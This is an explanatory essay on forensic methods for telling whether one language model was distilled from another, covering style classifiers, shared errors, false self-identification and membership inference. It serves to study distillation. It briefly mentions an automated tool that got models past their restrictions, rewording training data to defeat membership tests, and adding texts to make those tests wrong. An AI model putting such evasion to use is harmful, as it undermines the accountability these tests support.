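The best-known public claim based on style came from Copyleaks, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three different classifiers on texts from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models, and accepted a classification only if all three agreed. They then ran the classifiers on texts that four models outside those families had each written in reply to 13,000 prompts. The classifiers unanimously attributed 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI and disagreed on nearly all the rest.

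Bitton and colleagues concluded only that the two models had similar writing styles, and left the cause open. Tech.co went further in *Study*, writing that the finding supported OpenAI's and Microsoft's suspicions of foul play.

Bitton and colleagues measured Copyleaks's false positive rate of 0.04% on 200,000 texts from the four model families the classifiers were trained on, after setting aside those on which the classifiers disagreed. It is the rate at which a text from one of these families is attributed to another, such as a Claude text to Llama. It doesn't show how often text from an unfamiliar model with no connection to OpenAI would be identified as OpenAI's.

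The only evidence on that comes from the other three outside models. The classifiers disagreed on all of Grok-1's texts and 99.3% of Phi-4's, but attributed 26% of Mixtral's to OpenAI. DeepSeek-R1's result is therefore unusual. But Bitton and colleagues tested no students with known teachers, so their data don't yield a likelihood ratio for distillation. Results also depend heavily on the classifier, since Sun and colleagues' classifier attributed most of Phi-4's replies to ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

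A few months later, the developer Sam Paech used models' word choices to draw their family trees. *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (Breunig, 2025) describes how Paech has each model write fiction, lists the words and phrases it overuses, and feeds the lists to software that biologists use to infer evolutionary trees. The tree placed DeepSeek's earlier models near OpenAI's, but its May 2025 update of R1 near Google's Gemini. Paech concluded that DeepSeek had probably switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. iAfrica reported that another developer thought the new model's reasoning traces also resembled Gemini's.

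The switch is suggestive, because a change between two versions from the same developer needs some explanation. The tree is weaker evidence. Tree-building software generally draws a tree from any data it receives, and it assumes that each branch has one parent, whereas a language model can learn from several teachers at once. Habits also spread between models. Breunig notes that the name "Elara", once peculiar to certain models' fantasy stories, now turns up in many. AI Productivity's *178 AI Models Fingerprinted* reports that a 2026 comparison of 178 models by the website Rival Tips found nine groups whose members were more than 90% alike in style. Such similarity can't show which model in a group learned from which.

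### From resemblance to training

Controlled experiments leave little doubt that distillation passes on style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's replies and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling those two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Jang and colleagues followed thirteen public models through their stages of training. In every case, the student moved toward its teacher's style at the distillation step and remained closer to it than at the start through every later stage.

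An accuser has to infer training from resemblance, but resemblance can arise without any training. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, had one model take over a conversation that another had begun. A classifier recognised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's replies as not Claude Sonnet's 97% of the time when DeepSeek wrote on its own, but 72% of the time after four turns written by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Masking the few phrases the two models shared made no difference, so DeepSeek wasn't repeating Claude's sentences. When Tian had the earlier turns rewritten in a third model's style, the replies shifted toward that model instead. Investigators should therefore test a suspected model only in fresh conversations, and be wary of published transcripts where another model wrote some of the earlier text.

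Commercial models pose a harder problem because so many share a style. Ko and colleagues' method picked the right teacher for all six students whose teacher was known, attributing between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to that teacher. When they applied it to models with no acknowledged teacher, it attributed 93.8% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, 85.2% from Kimi-K2.6 and 84.7% from GLM 5.2 to Claude, and 90.6% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. These shares are as high as those for the known students, but Ko and colleagues do not claim that any of these four models was distilled.

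The results for Claude seem to be stronger evidence than the one for GPT. Five further models, including xAI's Grok-4.7 and Upstage's Solar-Open2, also came out closest to GPT, which suggests that a GPT-like style is close to the default. Developers can acquire it from published datasets or from AI-written pages on the open web. A Claude-like style is less common, and Anthropic had already accused the makers of MiniMax and Kimi on the basis of account records, so the style evidence for those two models is independent support. GLM's maker was not among the three laboratories named in that February announcement. GLM's score is almost the same as Kimi's, but with only three families to choose from, ATLAS can't distinguish a model that learned directly from Claude from one that learned from another model trained on Claude's outputs.

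Rawat and colleagues describe the ancestry of current models as "deeply entangled". For their controlled tests, they mostly chose teachers and students from different American companies, assuming that legal constraints had kept those companies from distilling one another's models. An investigator who already suspects a particular model can't choose models this way.

A model may still have been distilled from a suspected teacher even if their writing styles don't match. Jang and colleagues found that enough later fine-tuning on a different source could make the original teacher impossible to identify with any of the methods they tried.

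## Shared errors and models that give the wrong name

A student model can learn its teacher's mistakes as well as its style, and a shared mistake looks like much stronger evidence of distillation than a shared habit. Many writers favour the same phrases, but two people who give the same odd wrong answer probably didn't reach it separately. Courts have reasoned this way since the nineteenth century in cases about directories, maps and, later, software.

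### Copied mistakes in court

In *List Pub. Co. v. Keller* (1887), a federal court in New York compared two directories of fashionable New Yorkers. The newer one, the Social Register, had about 3,500 New York names, over 2,800 of which were also in its rival, The List. The judge considered that inconclusive, since two compilers looking for the same sort of people will find many of the same names. But the Social Register also repeated 39 of The List's errors, including misprints, wrong addresses, dead people and people who had never existed. The judge thought independent compilers were so unlikely to make the same mistakes that he presumed copying unless the defendant clearly showed otherwise. The defendant said his directory came from private visiting lists but never produced them, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction.

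A shared error is strong evidence of copying only if independent authors would almost never make it and had no common source for it. Publishers sometimes invent entries so that any copy will meet this condition. Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas telephone company, put fictitious listings in its directory to detect copying. Of the 46,878 listings in a competing directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four of the fictitious ones (*Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.*, 1991). The US Supreme Court nonetheless reversed the judgment in Rural's favour, because an alphabetical list of names and numbers isn't original enough for copyright. An invented entry can therefore prove copying without proving that the copying was unlawful.

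Mapmakers use invented streets and villages in the same way, but an invented entry loses its value as evidence once it spreads. In the 1920s two American mapmakers put an invented village on a map of New York State. A nearby fishing lodge later took the village's name, so other mapmakers could then record the name without copying the map.

Software bugs that nobody planted can serve the same purpose. In *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co., Ltd.* (2015), Autodesk accused a Chinese competitor, ZWSoft, of copying source code from its design program AutoCAD into ZWCAD+. The complaint relied partly on what the court summarised as "identical idiosyncrasies and bugs". When a user clicked away from a drawing of a clover and flower petals to colour it in, both programs coloured the petals but not the clover. Both also failed to trim certain lines where two overlapping shapes had similar radii. Digital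 Engineering 24/7 quoted Autodesk's argument that neither coincidence nor similar programming logic could have produced such duplication.

The court refused to dismiss the case, but it did not find that the bugs proved copying. At that stage, a US court has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The judge singled out ZWSoft's marketing as evidence of copying, because it promised a working environment "almost identical to AutoCAD". But the inference from the bugs turned out to be right. When the companies settled, Autodesk (2015) announced that ZWSoft had discovered that an employee had improperly used AutoCAD material, and that it had agreed to stop selling ZWCAD+.

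*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary from the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, treats the case as a model of how a plaintiff can infer use without seeing inside the defendant's systems. It also warns that comparing frontier AI systems is far harder than comparing two programs with identical interfaces. A more basic difficulty with language models is that independently made ones often make the same mistakes.

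### How often unrelated models agree when both are wrong

The best measurements come from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. To exclude agreement on correct answers, they looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

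On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, the average pair of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If models picked among the wrong options at random, the figure would be 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by choosing at random.

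Some of these models are related, but that explains little of the agreement on Helm. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression in which two models of average accuracy from different companies agree about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company adds about two percentage points. Accuracy matters much more, since the regression gives about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A concurrent study by Goel and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that takes account of the models' probabilities.

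Part of the reason is that some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A model that gets the capital of Australia wrong will probably choose Sydney rather than Hobart, whoever trained it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and better models may choose those more often. Models also learn from much of the same web text, including its mistakes. And since nobody knows the full training history of most of these models, some of the agreement between different companies' models may come from distillation, directly or through a common teacher. The 60% rate for models from different companies therefore can't be taken as the rate for models with no connection.

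Suppose an investigator finds 100 four-option questions that the suspected teacher and student both miss, and the two choose the same wrong option on 65 of them. Her conclusion depends almost entirely on the value she uses for p, the rate at which unrelated models choose the same wrong option when both miss a question. If the two models are unrelated, she should expect 100p matches, with a standard deviation of √(100 × p × (1 − p)).

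| Assumed agreement between unrelated models | Expected matches | Standard deviation | Position of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, random choice | 33 | 4.7 | 6.7 standard deviations above |
| 60%, average accuracy | 60 | 4.9 | 1 standard deviation above |
| 74%, high accuracy | 74 | 4.4 | 2 standard deviations below |

If unrelated models matched only as often as random choice predicts, they would almost never reach 65 matches. At the measured average rate, about 18% of unrelated pairs would match at least that often. If both models are strong, more than 65 matches should be expected even if they are unrelated.

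Asking more questions would not be enough to establish distillation. If two models gave the same wrong answer to 650 of the 1,000 questions they both missed, the result would be 3.2 standard deviations above the 600 expected at a 60% rate. But that calculation assumes that every unrelated pair has a true rate of exactly 60%, and some have higher rates for reasons other than distillation. The investigator needs to measure the rates for many unrelated pairs of similar accuracy on the same questions, and to find that the suspect pair's rate is well above their range.

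One pair on Helm was an exception. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 both missed about 22% of the questions, or some 3,100, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, differing on only about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. Even two Llama models with a known family connection agreed on only 97% of their joint errors. Convergence between good models can't plausibly account for 99.87%. Distillation doesn't seem the most likely explanation either, because a student reproduces its teacher imperfectly. It seems more likely that the same underlying model produced both sets of answers, or that someone mixed up the records, though the leaderboard alone isn't enough to tell.

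### Which errors would still be telling

A shared error is good evidence of distillation if it is rare among other models, nothing about the question leads to it, and it is absent from any source that both developers could have used. A made-up reference to a scientific paper, with a specific author, year and page range, could meet all three requirements, as could a wrong value in the middle of an obscure calculation. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia meets none of them.

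A shared error is much stronger evidence of distillation when unrelated models rarely make it. Suppose 60% of unrelated models make a certain mistake and 80% of the teacher's students do. Finding it in the suspect gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.80/0.60, or 1.3. If 1% of unrelated models and 30% of students make it, the ratio is 30, even though most students don't make the mistake. Two such errors would give a ratio of 900 if they were independent, but they wouldn't be independent if both came from the same web page.

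These figures are invented, and an investigator would have to measure the real ones on control models. The 40 mistakes that Zhang and colleagues' Stemma test looks for are suitably rare, and so were the bamboo-slip errors that Llama3-V shared with MiniCPM. But both examples concern copied weights, which carry over all of a model's errors. A student learns only the errors in the answers its developer collected. If the developer asked for computer code, the teacher's errors about minor poets won't be in the data. A developer who checks the answers before training on them will also remove many of the mistakes, so a lack of shared errors is weak evidence against distillation.

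In *Keller* the defendant failed because he couldn't produce the visiting lists he said he had used. An accused AI developer could more credibly point to a common source, such as a published dataset or a popular website. The investigator can at least search public text for the error and check whether models released before the teacher also make it.

### Models that call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

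A copier may also leave the owner's name in the copy. In *Lilith Games (Shanghai) Co. Ltd. v. uCool, Inc.* (2015), a Chinese game developer showed a federal court in California that a rival's game could display a pop-up window reading "LILITH GAMES ©". Lilith kept its source code on a secure server, and the court understood that players who downloaded Lilith's game did not receive the code, so the notice was hard to explain unless uCool had obtained it. The court concluded that Lilith would probably be able to prove that uCool had access to the code. It also concluded that the notice showed more than trivial copying, but it denied a preliminary injunction.

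Users have reported many cases of a language model introducing itself as a competitor's product. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), an early study of what it calls identity confusion, describes an exchange in which Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and sent the user to an OpenAI link. DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude, according to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

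But models also give the wrong name where distillation is an unlikely explanation. *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (2024) pointed out that Google's Gemini, prompted in Mandarin, called itself Wenxinyiyan, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese which model it was, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. It would be odd for a name learned from a teacher model to change with the language or wording of the question. These names are easier to explain as the ones that most often follow such a question in Chinese text.

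Wrong names are also common. The LessWrong post reports that 36 of 102 models named a different model on at least one prompt. A larger survey, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, put short questions such as "Who are you?" to 190 models. About 60% gave a name other than their official one at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named another developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic. Some named more than one, and models from StepFun, for example, appear under both OpenAI and DeepSeek. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI" as its developer, which doesn't suggest any real teacher.

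A single screenshot of a model calling itself ChatGPT is weak evidence that it was distilled from ChatGPT. Suppose a third of models that never trained on ChatGPT's answers would call themselves ChatGPT at least once if asked often enough. Even if every model distilled from ChatGPT did so, the likelihood ratio would be only 3. A model that gives the same wrong name in most of its answers is much more unusual and harder to explain.

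Some models claim a wrong identity when asked about it indirectly. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) gave 16 models twelve indirect prompts. The paper is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' test of the same name. One prompt asked the model to imagine a museum exhibit about itself and complete the sentence "This creation was developed by". Krishna and Jain held ten conversations per prompt, with up to three follow-up questions in each, and had a Gemini model judge the results. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74%, Step-3.5-Flash in 66% and Kimi-K2.5 in 61%. The rates for GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B were close to zero. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

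The results are consistent with the suspicion that Kimi and MiniMax learned from Claude, but they don't establish it. The prompts invite role-play, and when Krishna and Jain checked a sample by hand, they found that the judge did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged or fictional ones. They describe their results as correlative, not as concrete evidence. They also discuss an earlier study by Lee and colleagues (2025), which used an automated tool to get models past their restrictions and treated contradictions about identity as one measure of how far a model had been distilled. Lee and colleagues thereby assumed that these contradictions indicate distillation, which an investigator would need to prove.

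Wrong names can disappear quickly. The rate of wrong names fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi-K2.5 and Kimi-K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers may have trained the newer versions more firmly on their own identity, but haven't confirmed this. Ko and colleagues' style classifier still attributed most of Kimi-K2.6's texts to Claude, so a developer can apparently correct the name without changing the style. Grok's near-zero rate, given Musk's testimony about xAI and OpenAI's models, also suggests that a low rate doesn't rule out distillation.

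### Other reasons for a wrong name

When someone asks a language model who made it, the model produces a likely continuation based on its training and the text in its context, so the answer can be wrong. Since late 2022, people have posted many conversations on the web in which the assistant says it is ChatGPT, and developers who collect web pages for training will collect some of these too. *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* notes that AI-written text has become difficult to filter out of training data. The name "ChatGPT" is therefore weak evidence of distillation. The name of an obscure model, or a laboratory's unpublished code name for a model, would be stronger evidence, closer to Lilith's copyright notice.

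A service often gives a model instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. These can include the model's name, so the same model may identify itself correctly in its maker's app and wrongly when a developer connects to it without those instructions. A system prompt can also supply a false name, and some models can be misled by a user's suggestion alone. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not clearly recognize their own identity and were fairly easily confused about whether they were Claude. Four reasoning models gave the wrong model family in only 4 of 320 trials. An investigator should therefore ask a model to identify itself in a fresh conversation with no system prompt, avoid mentioning any model's name, and repeat the question many times in several languages.

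The investigator also has to know which model is answering. In January 2026 a user of Google's Antigravity programming tool selected Claude Opus 4.5, but the replies identified the model as Claude Sonnet 4. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), the user asked whether the tool had switched models or Opus was running under the wrong name, which was impossible to tell from the replies alone. Intermediaries such as OpenRouter, through which Krishna and Jain reached their 16 models, add to the uncertainty because they pass requests to many different hosts. A service may even substitute a competitor's model deliberately, as Moonshot allegedly did by serving Claude under Kimi's name. In that case "I am Claude" would be true, but it would not be evidence of how Kimi was trained. If the developer has published the weights, the investigator can avoid the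 problem by running the model herself.

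## Membership inference on the teacher's outputs

A student may assign unusually high probability to its teacher's answers even if it never repeats the teacher's mistakes or name, because training lowers a model's loss on the texts it trains on. An investigator who has some of the teacher's answers and access to the student's token probabilities can compute the student's loss on each answer and look for values that are suspiciously low. This is membership inference, which tries to distinguish texts in the training data (members) from all others (non-members). The technique goes back to *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which tested it on classifiers trained through commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, where even the fact that a person is included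 is private.

### Three scores worked by hand

The simplest score is the loss itself, the average of −log p over the text's tokens. Texts with a lower loss are on average more likely to be members, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains. The investigator picks a threshold and calls every text below it a member. But some texts are easy for any model. A chatbot will probably give "I hope this helps!" a low loss whether or not that sentence was in its training data. Two other standard scores try to correct for this:

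zlib score = loss / (size of the text in bytes after compression)

Min-K score = average of −log p over the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities

The zlib score divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size under zlib, a common compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so the division raises its score and makes it look less like a member of the training data. Min-K uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, on the theory that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable ones.

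Suppose the teacher once wrote "So both trains will meet at noon." and the student gives its eight tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| So | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| both | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| trains | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| will | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| meet | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| at | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| noon | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| . | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to 8.67, so the loss is 8.67/8, or 1.08. The sentence has 33 characters, which zlib turns into 41 bytes because zlib's overhead exceeds any saving on such a short text. The zlib score is therefore 1.08/41, or 0.026. With K set to 25, Min-K averages the two least probable tokens, "noon" and "both", and gives 2.65.

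To interpret any of these numbers, the investigator needs to know what the student's loss on the text would have been if it had not trained on it. If the student's loss is about 1.1 on similar answers it has never seen, then a loss of 1.08 is no evidence of training. Most of the difficulties with membership inference come from estimating this baseline.

### The record on large language models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested these three scores and two others on the open Pythia models. These models were trained on the Pile, a public dataset that comes with a separate set of texts they never saw. No score reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub code, where the highest was about 0.72. The first column of this table gives the results for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles.

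| Score | Ordinary unseen articles | Unseen articles with little shared wording | Articles from August 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Min-K | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |

The results are near chance partly because developers train large models on an enormous amount of text and usually pass over it about once. A single article changes the weights very slightly, and billions of later tokens change them further. When Duan and colleagues tested models trained on repeated data, the scores improved steadily with the number of repetitions.

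Another reason is that unseen texts are rarely entirely new. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia article also appeared in the training data, and the share was 77% for GitHub code. The second column of the table shows how much easier the task becomes when the non-members are articles that share at most 20% of their sequences with the training data.

The third column explains why some earlier studies reported much better results. The models' exact training data was unknown, so these studies counted articles from before the training cut-off as members and later articles as non-members. Later articles describe new events and use new terms, so a model assigns them lower probability for reasons unrelated to membership.

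Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed in *LLM Dataset Inference* that a membership inference score can detect the age of a text rather than whether the model was trained on it. On a benchmark of older Wikipedia articles, which the model had seen in training, and newer ones, which it had not, Min-K had an AUC of about 0.7. When they replaced the older articles with others from the same period that the model had also never seen, the AUC was still 0.7. An investigator could easily mistake age for membership with a teacher's outputs too, for example by comparing answers that a suspect account received last year with answers that a newer version of the teacher wrote this year.

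These tests were weak, and a stronger one might have done better. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. For each suspect model, they trained 128 comparison models, each on a random half of a pool of texts. About half the comparison models were therefore trained on any given text, and the losses of the two halves on that text formed two distributions. The attack, called LiRA, tests which distribution the suspect's loss fits better.

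After one pass over a dataset of the usual size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on model size. Training one model for two passes on half as much text raised its AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were members. Half the texts in the pool were members, so being ranked in the top 1,000 has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5. For many texts, changing the random order of the training data could change whether the attack classified them as members.

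Banaei and Shahzad (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to ideal conditions. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each of 7,814 matched pairs of documents, a coin flip decided which one to insert. The institute's own release saw the same data in that stage except for the inserted documents, so it showed how the model would have behaved without them. Even with that comparison, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%, although its AUC was 0.767. Scores that used the suspect model alone stayed within 0.07 of chance.

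### Fine-tuned students

Distillation usually happens during fine-tuning, which makes membership inference easier. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, developers often train on them several times, and less training follows that could overwrite what the model learned. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 short news passages. At a false positive rate of 1%, their test identified 82.6% of the passages. It identified only 1.5% when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For Llama 2-7B, the figures were 99.0% without LoRA and 17.6% with it.

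These results depend on having the model from before fine-tuning. Across their main experiments, raw loss had an average AUC of only about 0.65, compared with 0.90 for their method. A set of 10,000 passages is also much smaller than the 1.2 million prompts of OpenThoughts 3. Commercial students normally go through further training after learning from the teacher.

The investigator also has to score the text that the developer used. When Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in texts the model had been trained on with words of similar meaning, a loss threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts flagged less than 3% of the altered ones. Part of the effect is probably because the substitutions made the prose clumsier. Still, if a developer rewords the teacher's answers before training, the provider's records no longer match the training data.

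Counting close paraphrases as members doesn't fully solve this. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, showed that someone who controls the training data can add texts that make a test give the wrong answer for a chosen text. Existing tests performed well below chance when texts were added this way.

An investigator who lacks the exact training texts could instead score the candidate teachers' answers to new questions, because a student should assign higher probability to its own teacher's writing even when it has never seen the particular answer. Rawat and colleagues tried this on their 19 distilled students, with four candidate teachers for each. Raw loss and Min-K each identified the right teacher for two of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, and for none of the twelve students of the other two teachers. The zlib score identified the right teacher for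 all seven Llama students but for none of the other twelve. This pattern probably means the score reflects how predictable each candidate's prose is in general. The next section describes a method that largely removes this bias by subtracting the loss under an earlier version of the student.

### Which questions the student has seen

Sometimes the investigator has a question that may have been in the training set but not the answer that went with it. A teacher rarely writes the same long answer twice, and developers seldom publish the data they select. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* proposes a score for this case called Token Probability Deviation. The investigator sends the student the question, has it choose the most probable token at every step, and records the probabilities of the first 300 tokens. The score is

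S = (1/E) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^0.6

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token and E is the number of tokens with a probability below one. The exponent makes small departures from certainty count for more. If two such tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, the score is 0.11. If they have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, it is 0.41. A low score suggests that the student has seen the question.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model was trained for five passes on four-fifths of a small distillation dataset, and the remaining fifth supplied the unseen questions. Results varied greatly by dataset. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.918 on S1, whose reasoning traces came from Google's Gemini, 0.728 on a set called LIMO, and 0.649 on S1.1, whose traces came from DeepSeek-R1. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method identified 47% of the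 seen questions from S1 and 11% of those from S1.1. Each of those two tests had 200 unseen questions, so the 1% rate means two false positives. Scores based only on the question's wording, including loss, zlib and Min-K, had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.58.

The method was designed to find benchmark questions that had leaked into training, and its formula has no term for a teacher. A student could be confident about a question because it trained on Gemini's answer, R1's or a human's. This limitation matters in a dispute because the prompts sent to a teacher usually come from the customer. If a provider shows that a suspect model has seen the questions a certain account asked, the developer can reply that it wrote those questions itself and trained on its own answers to them.

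### Pooling many texts

A signal too weak to classify one text can still be decisive over a thousand. Dataset inference, as Maini and colleagues adapted it to language models, asks whether a model trained on a whole collection. The owner supplies a sample of the suspected texts and a comparison sample that is private but otherwise of exactly the same kind. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Split each sample into two parts, A and B.
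2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text, including variants of loss, zlib and Min-K.
3. Use the A parts to fit a linear model that weights the scores according to how well they separate the two samples.
4. Apply the weights to the B parts and test whether the average results differ.

Pooling texts can make a weak membership signal detectable. Suppose the suspected texts score on average 0.2 standard deviations closer to membership than the private ones. This difference is nearly useless for classifying a single text, with an AUC of about 0.56. With 100 texts in each sample, the gap is 1.4 times its standard error, and the p-value is about 0.08. With 1,000 in each, it is 4.5 times its standard error, and the p-value is about four in a million.

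On a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the method gave p-values below 0.1, often far below, for all 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 texts from each. For more than half the parts, about 100 texts were enough. When Maini and colleagues compared two samples the model had not been trained on, no p-value fell below 0.1. But 0.1 is a lenient threshold, and 20 comparisons with no false positives are consistent with a false positive rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

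Pooling also magnifies the effect of any other difference between the samples, so the method is only as reliable as the match between them. If the private texts are slightly less polished or slightly newer than the suspected ones, a thousand of them will produce a tiny p-value even for a model that trained on neither sample.

It also requires the student's loss, whereas two later methods work from text alone. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes fine-tuning the suspect model on part of the collection and measuring how far its replies shift, which requires a service that lets customers fine-tune. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) fails when the developer used less than half of the texts, so it would miss a company that collects a teacher's answers and trains on only the best third.

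### The missing counterfactual

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object to using any of these scores as proof. A test is convincing only if it rarely leads to a false accusation. For a particular model and text, the false positive rate is the probability that the test would still be positive if the developer removed the text from the training data and trained the model again. Measuring that rate would require repeating the training many times. Outsiders have neither the data nor the training recipe, and for a large model nobody could afford it.

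Researchers have tried several substitutes, but Zhang and colleagues argue that none of them is sound. The most obvious is to run the test on other texts that the model certainly never saw and count the false alarms. Suppose that a model trained without the disputed text would still, by chance, give it a low loss half the time, but would always give other unseen texts a high loss. The true false positive rate for the disputed text is then 50%, but the investigator will find no false alarms among the other texts, however many she tries. The other texts may also differ in kind from the disputed one, as the newer Wikipedia articles did.

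An investigator can reduce that difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the training cut-off, but the method then works only for texts from those few weeks. The developer may also have collected the source of those texts well before the cut-off, in which case the supposed members were never in the training data. Stated cut-off dates can be unreliable too, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data is more recent than the official date.

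Maini and colleagues suggested that an author could test whether a model was trained on a published text by comparing that text with unpublished drafts of it. But a final version is usually better than a draft, so a model may assign it a higher probability even if it was trained on neither. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally well have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan fiction and Wikipedia pages about them.

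A popular teacher's answers spread in the same way, so a student can pick up the teacher's phrasing even if its developer never collected any of those answers. Distillation would produce a low loss on the teacher's text, but the investigator can't tell how low the student's loss would have been without distillation.

The objection is somewhat weaker for fine-tuned students than for models trained from scratch, because repeating a fine-tuning run costs far less. Chen and Du trained 50 clean students for this purpose, but the students were small, and Chen and Du knew the whole training recipe. In a real dispute, only the accused developer could repeat its own run without the disputed data, and anyone with enough access to order that rerun could instead search the training set for the teacher's answers.

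### Randomly chosen texts

Zhang and colleagues offer a test that requires no retraining. The owner of a text prepares, say, 100 equally plausible versions of it, publishes one at random and keeps the other 99 secret. Later, she ranks all 100 by the suspect model's loss. If the model never trained on the published version, and nothing else in its training depended on which version she drew, that version is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of having the lowest loss. In general, a test that flags the model when the published version is among the k lowest of N has a false positive rate of at most k/N. This bound holds for any model and any training recipe because the randomness comes from the owner's draw.

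Few authors write this way, so Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random strings or watermarks to ordinary texts, which a later section covers. A teacher's provider is in a better position, though Zhang and colleagues do not discuss that case. A language model normally picks its tokens at random, so each answer it sends is one draw from many possible answers. If the provider has kept the prompt, the exact version of the model and the settings, it can draw more answers to the same prompt and keep them private.

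Suppose the provider generates two answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a suspect account, sends one and keeps the other private. If the student never trained on the sent answers, it should have a lower loss on the sent answer than on the private one for about 500 prompts, with a standard deviation of 16. If the count is 560, the p-value is below one in 10,000. The test would directly address the most common innocent explanations, because general resemblance to the teacher can't produce this result when the teacher generated both answers in the same style.

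The difference may be small and hard to detect, because training on one answer to a prompt also makes the student assign higher probability to other answers to it. The provider would probably need many prompts and the student's token probabilities. Answers that the provider generated without randomness would be useless. The provider would also have to choose the prompts before seeing the student's losses. If the customer had posted the answers online, a positive result would show that the student had trained on them, but not that its developer had collected them from the provider.

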